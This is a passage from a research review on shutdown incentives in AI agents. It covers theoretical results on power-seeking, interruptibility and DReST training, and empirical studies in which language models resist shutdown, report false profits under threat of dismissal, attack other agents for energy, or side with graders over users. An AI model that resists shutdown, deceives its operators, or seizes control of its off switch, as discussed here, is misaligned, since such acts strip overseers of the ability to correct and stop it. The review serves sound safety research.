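An agent that will probably be shut down if it plays safe can have the same reason to gamble as the starving bird. Suppose the operators will shut it down unless it scores at least 80 on a test. A careful approach gives normally distributed scores with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, so the agent passes 2% of the time. A bold approach lowers the mean to 65 but raises the standard deviation to 20, so the agent passes 23% of the time.

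If continuing is worth 50 and shutdown is worth 0, the bold approach adds about 10 to the agent's expected return, so the agent should choose it unless it reduces immediate reward by more than that. But if continuing were worth −50, the agent should choose the careful approach, because it makes failure, and therefore shutdown, more likely.

Near-certain shutdown can also make an agent reckless, because it has little expected future reward to lose. An agent that has a 5% chance of continuing, and would then earn a return of 50, should take any immediate gain above 2.5, even if doing so makes shutdown certain. Telling an agent that shutdown is almost inevitable therefore removes most of shutdown's deterrent effect.

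### Why most reward functions count against shutdown

We can use the inequality only if we know the reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what can be predicted without knowing it. In their small example, an agent at a junction can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and can't come back. It can stay forever in one place on the left or in either of two places on the right. If it maximises average reward over unlimited time, only the reward where it settles matters.

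Suppose the three places where the agent can settle and the shutdown state have four different rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign them. The agent could also alternate between two states on the left, which can only lower shutdown's share further. With 1,000 places to settle, shutdown would be best in about one arrangement in 1,000.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, exchanging shutdown's reward with that of another place where the agent could stay makes that place better than shutdown. Each reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that doesn't. By "most", Turner and colleagues mean that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour an alternative as favour shutdown.

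"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the most reward an agent could collect from that state, averaged over possible reward functions, excluding the reward for the state itself and rescaling the result. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

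Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, ignoring the game's usual score. In their example, moving left kills the player immediately and leaves only one possible future, while every other direction leaves thousands. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to move left, even though few of them resemble the real score.

The shutdown theorem assumes a finite set of observable states, an optimal policy and no discounting. If an agent at the junction looks only one step ahead, shutdown and the two room entrances are equally likely to carry the highest reward, so shutdown is best a third of the time. A shorter horizon weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown here, as it does in the inequality.

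Turner and colleagues also let the shutdown state give its own reward forever, and that reward can be the highest of all. Most learners instead set the value after termination to zero. A survival bonus that adds 1 to every state's reward therefore also adds 1 to shutdown in Turner's model, and the best choice stays the same. In an ordinary learner, the same bonus could turn shutdown from the best choice into the worst. A designer who knows the reward and the value of termination should use the inequality, because a count over other reward functions gives no further information.

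### What the count leaves out

Counting rearrangements gives a probability only if each one is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards. Thorstad (2026) takes this point further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent maximises the values it has, so what it would do with rearranged values is little evidence of how it will behave unless training could easily have produced those values instead.

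His counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the agent can settle in 30 states in Dreamland and three in the rooms, the best one is in Dreamland in 30 of every 33 arrangements. The theorem would then imply that most agents choose to count sheep forever.

Thorstad is sympathetic to the reply that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same and value them alike, but accepting it means dropping the assumption that rearranged rewards are equally likely. If a modeller can reverse the prediction by splitting a harmless state into many, the number of states alone is weak evidence about any real agent.

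In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires and towards keeping options open. A simple example shows the bias against chance. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin-flip between C and D, and the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin-flip is best only 29% of the time, rather than a third, because its value is the average of two draws and so is less likely to be very high. The agent therefore often looks risk-averse even though it is risk-neutral about value.

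Gallow's results offer limited support for a general drive to survive. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that an agent can be biased towards having options without being biased towards making them as likely as possible to last. An agent's aversion to chance can even favour shutdown, if the agent can predict what follows shutdown better than what follows its continued operation.

### What carries over from training

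All these arguments concern agents that choose the best policy for some reward, but training produces a policy that did well in the situations encountered in training. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but Turner has also argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this argument as a caution against applying the theorems to trained systems, and calls it an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable.

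Reward changes the agent's policy during training, but the resulting policy need not calculate or seek reward. Suppose a delivery robot's training reward is −1 per step and 80 for a delivery. The robot may learn to pursue deliveries without learning to dislike the steps. If a delivery is so far away that the step penalties would outweigh the 80, shutting down would earn more reward than continuing, but the robot may still resist shutdown because it would prevent the delivery. V_on and V_off can predict the robot's behaviour only if they measure what it actually pursues, and the designer's reward is evidence of this but may not match it.

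Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the swapping argument to goals learned in training. They assume that training determines the agent's reward function only in the states the agent visited, and that every function compatible with good training behaviour is equally likely. The agent reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. If shutdown is best under one learned function, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown worse, provided the agent discounts the future very little. With nine such states, shutdown is best under at most one function in ten.

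In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that training doesn't constrain how a model behaves in unfamiliar states. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it never encountered one in training. He expects a model to generalise about shutdown requests in the same way. This is a strong objection to treating every goal compatible with training as equally likely, but it doesn't establish which lesson the model will carry over. Thorstad also accepts that developers might improve safety by including more shutdown requests in training.

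Thorstad also argues that a request can change the agent's estimate of what continuing is worth. Suppose an agent expects a return of 50 from continuing. A person urgently asks it to stop, and the agent now thinks there is a 10% chance that continuing would cause a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55, so the agent prefers shutdown. The request has this effect only if the disaster counts as a loss by the agent's own standards. If the agent cares only about deliveries, it may learn nothing from the request except that someone is about to interrupt the deliveries.

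The end of a training episode may not resemble shutdown. A walking robot whose episodes end when it falls learns to correct its balance, but if nobody switched it off in training, it has had no chance to associate a hand on the power switch with lost reward. For a language model that earns reward for each complete response, finishing the response ends the episode and is a normal part of success. A shutdown halfway through, before the model has earned anything, resembles failure. This suggests that interrupting unfinished work would produce more resistance than shutting the model down after the work is done.

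Whether an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. An agent that cares only about the current episode loses nothing if its operators delete it after the episode ends. It has a reason to resist shutdown at step 10 of a 50-step episode, but not at step 50. An agent that cares about deliveries in general could have a reason to resist both.

Training can favour longer-range behaviour even when the designer tries to rule it out. In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested agents in a game where cooperating lowers the present reward but raises the next one. The agents counted only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. But agents could learn to cooperate under population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring agents with altered copies of the best. This selection compared total reward over many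 steps, including the delayed gains that each agent's own learning rule ignored.

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 1 and raises its next reward by 2. An agent that always cooperates gains about 1 more per step than one that never does, so selection on total reward will favour it. Similarly, a developer who compares policies by their total output over several months could favour one that avoids interruptions, even if each learning update counted reward from only one episode. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving agents between environments during training so that an agent doesn't benefit from its own earlier choices.

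### Interruptions that leave no trace in the estimates

Keeping interruptions out of a learner's value estimates can prevent it from learning to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example of what can happen when they are included. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The outdoor job therefore averages 0.5 (ignoring the time spent going outside), and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the designer wanted it to prefer the outdoor job.

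As a remedy, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, in which the operator makes the agent follow other instructions, rather than as an event in the environment. They then use a learning rule that the forced actions don't affect.

Q-learning estimates values as if the operator will never interrupt, but forced actions lower SARSA's estimates, just as random exploratory steps do in the cliff-walking task. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, a route that earns 1 per step is worth 2 without interruptions, and a route that earns 0.9 per step is worth 1.8. The better route passes through a state where the operator may force an action that earns nothing. If that happens at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75 and SARSA learns to avoid it, while Q-learning still values it at 2.

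A small change to SARSA keeps interruptions from biasing what it learns. The learner updates its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and this modified SARSA both learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, as long as the agent keeps exploring enough. Interruptions therefore have to be random at first, and their probability can approach 1 only slowly.

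The proof for these two methods also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent shutdown. It does cover a robot that resumes work after someone moves it, but that robot acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it makes no preparations. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent with a stop scheduled for 2 a.m. should put its work in order first, which may require a completely different solution.

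They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could have the same property. Thornley and colleagues say the approach doesn't work with policy gradient methods, which include PPO. They add that an agent never rewarded for avoiding shutdown could still avoid it in a new situation.

### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley and colleagues instead want to train agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The researchers define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

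In Thornley and colleagues' main example, an agent has four steps to collect coins on a small grid, and pressing a button gives it four more. It can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button and a coin worth 3 if it does. An ordinary learner learns to press the button almost every time. The researchers want the agent to press it half the time and collect the best available coin in either case.

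The training method, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), works as follows.

1. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, 64 in their experiment, with no memory of earlier runs.
2. The trainer divides the value of the coins collected, c, by m, the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Ignoring discounting, the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 3 in a long run both score 1.
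3. The trainer multiplies this score by a factor that is lower for lengths the agent has already chosen often.
4. The learner maximises the total over the whole series of runs.

The reward in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factors for the first three runs are:

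| Run | Earlier choices | Factor for a short run | Factor for a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Long | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Long, long | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 3 | One of each | 1 | 1 |

Over 64 runs, an agent that always presses the button and collects the best coin totals about 19. An agent that collects coins equally well but presses the button with probability one half averages about 67. If the agent could remember its choices, it could also score well with a fixed sequence, such as alternating, but without memory it has to randomise. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this total chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each length.

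A deployed agent rarely chooses exactly how long it runs. Its actions mostly change the odds of running for different lengths of time, and even if it chose between lengths at random in training, it might still give up reward to improve those odds. Thornley and colleagues argue that this would be self-defeating, like deciding to settle a question with a coin flip and then paying to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such behaviour, but call the argument somewhat speculative.

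*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which extended DReST to neural networks and language models, describes the pattern that should result. The agent works out an option's expected value given each possible length, then adds up these values without weighting them by the probability of each length. In the next example, an agent can accept the current risk of an early shutdown or spend 1 unit to reduce it.

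| | Accept the risk | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 50% | 40% |
| Return with early shutdown | 10 | 9 |
| Return without it | 50 | 49 |
| Ordinary expected return | 30 | 33 |
| Unweighted sum | 60 | 58 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because its expected gain, 0.1 × (50 − 10) = 4, is more than the cost of 1. The agent that uses the unweighted sum doesn't resist, because p no longer affects its choice and only the cost remains.

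This protection depends on resistance lowering the agent's return. Suppose the agent could resist by taking over the server that controls its off switch, and the extra computing power would raise the return it gets if it isn't shut down early to 60. The unweighted sum for resisting would then be 69, and the agent would resist. Thornley and colleagues therefore assume that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length and better at one. For that to hold here, the agent would need a way to get the computing power without interfering with the switch.

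Thorstad objects that indifference to run length makes agents less useful. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 while a DReST agent averages 50.5. The DReST agent still gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that total coins collected would better fit the everyday meaning of usefulness, but they reject that target because it would reward a preference for longer runs.

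A similar loss could occur in deployment if a breakdown counts as the end of a trajectory. The agent in the table would not spend 1 unit on maintenance that made an early breakdown less likely, either. Designers would have to reward the maintenance separately or have someone else do it.

### Making agents risk-averse

Another proposal changes the agent's attitude to risk rather than its interest in its future. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) aims to make deals with misaligned AI systems feasible by training models on written descriptions of a risk-averse character. Suppose a misaligned system can either cooperate for a guaranteed 30 units of resources or rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining 100 units and a 50% chance of being shut down with nothing. A risk-neutral system rebels, because its expected gain is 50 units. A system that values resources by their square root accepts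 the deal, because it values rebelling only as much as a guaranteed 25 units.

Risk aversion favors cooperation when cooperation is the safe option, but it can make an agent avoid shutdown when shutdown is the risk. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a shutdown that leaves it with nothing, and otherwise collects 50. A risk-neutral agent would give up at most 5 to remove that chance. An agent that values its return by the square root would give up as much as 9.5, for the same reason that people buy insurance. A developer who wants a risk-averse agent to accept shutdown therefore has to guarantee it something of value afterwards.

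The training in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* also increased models' preference for immediate rewards. By the inequality, this should weaken the incentive to avoid shutdown, since later rewards count for less. But it would also make a deal less attractive if the payment came later, and give the system less to lose by breaking the deal. The paper advises against using risk-aversion training as a safety measure until researchers understand such side effects.

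## Evidence on self-preservation in trained agents

If an agent avoids shutdown because of the reward it was trained on, changing that reward should change how much the agent gives up to keep running. Most experiments instead change the prompt or situation of an already trained model. They can show when a model avoids shutdown, but not whether its training reward is the cause.

### Small agents and matched models

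In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tasks small enough for researchers to see what an agent has learned. In the off-switch task, the direct path to a goal crosses a square where an interruption stops the agent half the time. A short detour leads to a button that disables the interruption. An agent that counts interruptions as lost reward should learn to press the button. Because the reward and the chance of interruption are fixed, researchers can use the task to compare learning methods but not to measure how the incentive changes with the reward.

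DReST gives an agent less reward for run lengths it has already chosen often, so that it has no reason to prefer long runs. Thornley and colleagues first showed that the method works for simple agents on small grids. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks, some with DReST and some with an ordinary reward for coins, and tested them on new grids.

Cullen and colleagues scored how evenly each agent chose between short and long runs, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for a 50–50 split. The ordinary agents scored 0 and the DReST agents about 0.75, roughly a 79–21 split. The DReST agents collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64–67% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

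The same team further trained four small language models on written choices about when to shut down and how well to do a task. Half the copies of these models received DReST rewards, and the other half received a reward proportional to the task score. Their training was otherwise the same. The team then tested whether the models would give something up for better odds of a late shutdown, a choice that was not in the training.

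In one example, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which allows work worth 3 points, and a 35% chance of a late one, which allows work worth 9. It can intervene to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but this takes time and lowers both scores by 2. Intervening raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score should do it. An agent with no preference between run lengths shouldn't, because intervening lowers its score at either length. The table shows how often the models intervened, including in a second test where intervening raised the expected score by only about 0.4.

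| Model | No further training | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Since the matched copies differ only in their reward, the drop is good evidence that reward can change how readily a model gives something up for a longer run. Added randomness can't fully explain the drop, because randomness would push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below that. The DReST models still made this trade in most answers on the main test. The figures come from a rerun in October 2026, after Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results.

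The high rates don't show that these models want to keep running, because the same choice also raised the expected score. In a control test, the models could do better work by accepting a higher chance of early shutdown, and those with no further training accepted in at least 97% of answers. A model that valued running for its own sake should have accepted less often.

### Reinforcement learning and instrumental goals

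*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark has 76 tasks in six categories, including avoiding shutdown and deceiving people. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they also differ in size, data and the rest of their training.

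*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Another language model judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question.

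| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate peaked early in reinforcement learning, but much of the rise came before that stage. The interval at the peak includes the earlier rate of 38.2%, so the evidence for a further rise is much weaker than the evidence for the later fall. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training.

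A checker that rewards correct answers gives no reward for running longer, so the incentive account doesn't predict that this training will increase shutdown avoidance. The study can't test that account because it varied the stage of training, not the reward. The measurements are also rough, since a second judge agreed with the first on 88% of responses at the end of training but only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a model that had learned to reason at greater length may sometimes have been cut off before describing a plan.

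### Survival in simulations and stories

A language model may also act to survive because its training text contains a great deal about people and animals that do. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used eight models to control agents on a grid. An agent loses energy at every step and dies when it runs out, but the standard instructions don't tell it to survive.

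In one test, two agents started with 20 units of energy each, with no more available. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. The reported averages and spreads imply six trials per model, so 83% means five of six. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in only one of six trials.

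In another test, seven of the eight models always followed instructions to fetch treasure when the path was safe. When the path crossed lethal poison, four models complied in only a third of trials. Avoiding the poison could serve the task as well as survival, though, because a dead agent can't deliver treasure.

Masumori and Ikegami varied scarcity and wording but did not train any models. They attribute the behaviour to habits learned from large amounts of text. The effect of the word "game" fits this explanation, since the word changed the story but not the agents' energy. A stronger test would be to train matched models on text with and without survival stories.

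In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four models prepared a company's annual reports after reading in the prompt that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All the reports were accurate in the two profitable years. In the next three years, when the company lost money, the share that reported a false profit rose from 35% to 50% and then 70%, out of 20 reports a year. The threat was present in every year, so comparing the years can't show whether it caused the false reports or whether the models would have written them anyway, on the assumption that the company wanted good news. Repeating the loss-making years without the threat would separate these explanations.

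Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written cases in which an ethical choice might lead to shutdown and a harmful one would prevent it. Each model wrote a thought for users to see and an "inner" thought that nobody else would see, and made a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones, while one Qwen reasoning model chose it in 25.3% of its public thoughts and 1.3% of its inner ones. Asking for a secret thought invites a model to write one that differs from the public version, so these choices may reflect how such stories usually go more than what the model would do.

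The same data give little support to the idea that more reinforcement learning makes models more self-preserving. Lu and colleagues tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of two sizes of Qwen model. Developers usually train reasoning versions with more reinforcement learning, but the reasoning versions chose the harmful option less often in their inner thoughts. The rates for the larger size were 53% with reasoning and 89% without, and for the smaller size 1% and 41%. The versions may also differ in other ways.

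Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the models associated with self-preservation, and they could adjust the harmful choices by strengthening or weakening it. The models' idea of a self-preserving character therefore influences their answers, but this result doesn't show whether the models learned that idea from text or from reward.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models and found that several leading models sometimes avoid shutdown to finish a simple task (*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*).

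How often the models avoided shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88–95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user instructed them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave this instruction priority over all others.

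In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same kind of test. They concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when they were told that a more capable system was about to replace them and that they would not survive the change, although a model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more.

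Avoiding shutdown to finish a task is still instrumental self-preservation, but the DeepMind analysis is evidence against survival being a separate goal. The analysis also fits the shutdown inequality if a clear instruction changes what counts as success, so that finishing the task by ignoring a stop request no longer has any value.

Models sometimes fail to stop even when clearly asked to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of coding work and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

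In a smaller set of tests where the models had no way to check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23% instead of zero. Some of that caution is useful. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in data files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none.

The models' stated reasons mostly concerned the request or the task. In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, and in 22% it was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, the models gave no reason in about half of the failures. A stated reason may not be what caused the behaviour, so comparing behaviour across requests is more informative.

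A message that the task had been cancelled led to the fewest failures in all three settings, as expected if models keep working in order to finish. But the message also didn't mention shutdown, so a model acting to preserve itself would have had less to resist too. The plain request to stop working helps distinguish these explanations, because it didn't mention shutdown either but still caused the most failures in the developers' sessions, 2.7% against 0.3% for cancellation. In those sessions, at least, the models seem to have been resisting leaving the work rather than being shut down.

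The timing of failures could also help distinguish a reward for completing the task from a reward for each step. An interruption forfeits the most reward just before the end if reward comes only on completion, but at the beginning if it comes at every step. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last, which fits a reward for completion. On Terminal-Bench, they peaked at 4.5% near the middle, where models more often put the task first or called it nearly finished, and fell to 1.9% in the last tenth. There was no clear trend in the developers' sessions.

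Biyani and colleagues varied the request, its timing and the means of checking it, but not the models' training. They also tested only goals given in the prompt. A model that acquired a goal in training might behave differently.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model might insist on finishing a task because it expects a grader to reward finished work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such beliefs. They took versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit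 promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though this trend varied in strength. Choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. In a separate test, a copy of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its training tasks shifted by 86 points towards whatever the grader supposedly favored, compared with 33 for the original model.

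Højmark and colleagues varied what the models believed about reward, which is closer to varying the reward itself than changing the prompt is, but they did not measure shutdown avoidance. A model that seeks a grader's approval should stop readily if it believes the grader rewards stopping, and carry on if it believes the grader rewards finishing. Researchers could test this directly with a pair of documents, one describing a grader that rewards stopping and the other a grader that rewards finishing.

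*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to predict when reward-seeking should emerge. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can increase reward on all the training tasks, while a habit that suits one task may not help on others. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

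Seeking reward doesn't necessarily give a model a lasting interest in survival. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that want a high reward in the current episode from models with related aims, such as staying in use. A model of the first kind has no reason to resist a shutdown that comes after its reward is settled. Trying to shut down one group of models during a task and another after it has ended would help distinguish the two kinds of model.

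### Are risk attitudes stable enough to predict from?

Developers might hope to predict a model's behaviour near shutdown from the risks it takes elsewhere. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks in which information arrives step by step: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money between investments. Each model completed 100 trials per task, whereas the coin-game test produced only one answer for each model and prompt.

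The models rated the danger from 0 to 100 and then made a decision, which Sun and colleagues scored on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. A model counts as bolder if it makes bolder decisions at the same level of self-rated danger.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of risk-taking on all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, taking the most risk with the drone and the least on the other two tasks. If the orders were random, the chance of any five models agreeing this well would be at most 1 in 2,400, so the agreement is probably not due to chance. But testing Grok 4 only on investments would have wrongly suggested that it would be cautious with the drone. The models' sensitivity to rising danger also varied from task to task.

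The measure is not a risk attitude in the strict sense, because the models didn't choose between fixed and variable amounts with the same mean. The triage task penalises underestimating a patient's urgency more heavily than overestimating it, so even a risk-neutral model should be cautious there. The measure also depends on the models' danger ratings, so if two models make identical decisions, the one that gives higher ratings will look bolder.

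These results could help a developer guess which of two models will be more cautious on a similar task, but they give no basis for predicting which will avoid shutdown, because none of the tasks tested what a model would give up to keep running.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would train three groups of otherwise identical agents, varying the constant added to each step's reward in the first group, the horizon in the second, and the reward received at shutdown in the third. The experimenter would then let each agent give up some reward to make shutdown less likely, and increase the amount required until the agent declined. It would be just as important to let the agents give up reward to make shutdown more likely, because some of them can be expected to do that instead.

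By the shutdown inequality, if an undiscounted agent earns 0.5 per step from its work and nothing after shutdown, adding 0.5 to each step should double what it will pay to make shutdown less likely. Subtracting 1 from each step instead should make it pay the original price to make shutdown more likely. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Change | If the agent maximises its training reward | If it wants to finish the task | If it imitates text about survival |
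|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step constant goes from positive to negative | May go from avoiding shutdown to seeking it | Little change | Little change |
| Longer horizon, same task | Pays more if later steps earn reward | Little change | Little change |
| Payment on shutdown | Pays less, or seeks shutdown | Little change | Little change |
| Shutdown comes after the task is done | Pays only if more reward would follow | Doesn't pay | May still pay |
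| Prompt calls shutdown "death" | No change | No change | Pays more |

The training episodes would have to vary in length, or the constant would not affect which policy is best. The agents should also be about equally good at the task, because a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in self-preservation. For example, a large survival bonus can leave a walking robot standing still. On a tiny grid, any learner that finds the best policy must follow the inequality, so the result would mainly confirm the mathematics. Testing language models would be more informative, because what they learned from text or earlier training might outweigh the new reward.

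Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Reda and colleagues trained otherwise identical walkers with three different survival bonuses, and Pardo and colleagues changed how learners treated a time limit, but both measured only task performance, not how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. Cullen and colleagues did let models give something up to delay shutdown, and compared models that differed only in their reward. However, they compared only DReST and one ordinary reward, and did not separately vary the per-step constant, the horizon or the reward on shutdown. Their results show that changing the reward can lower the amount a model will give up to delay shutdown, but not whether that amount rises, falls and changes sign as the inequality predicts.
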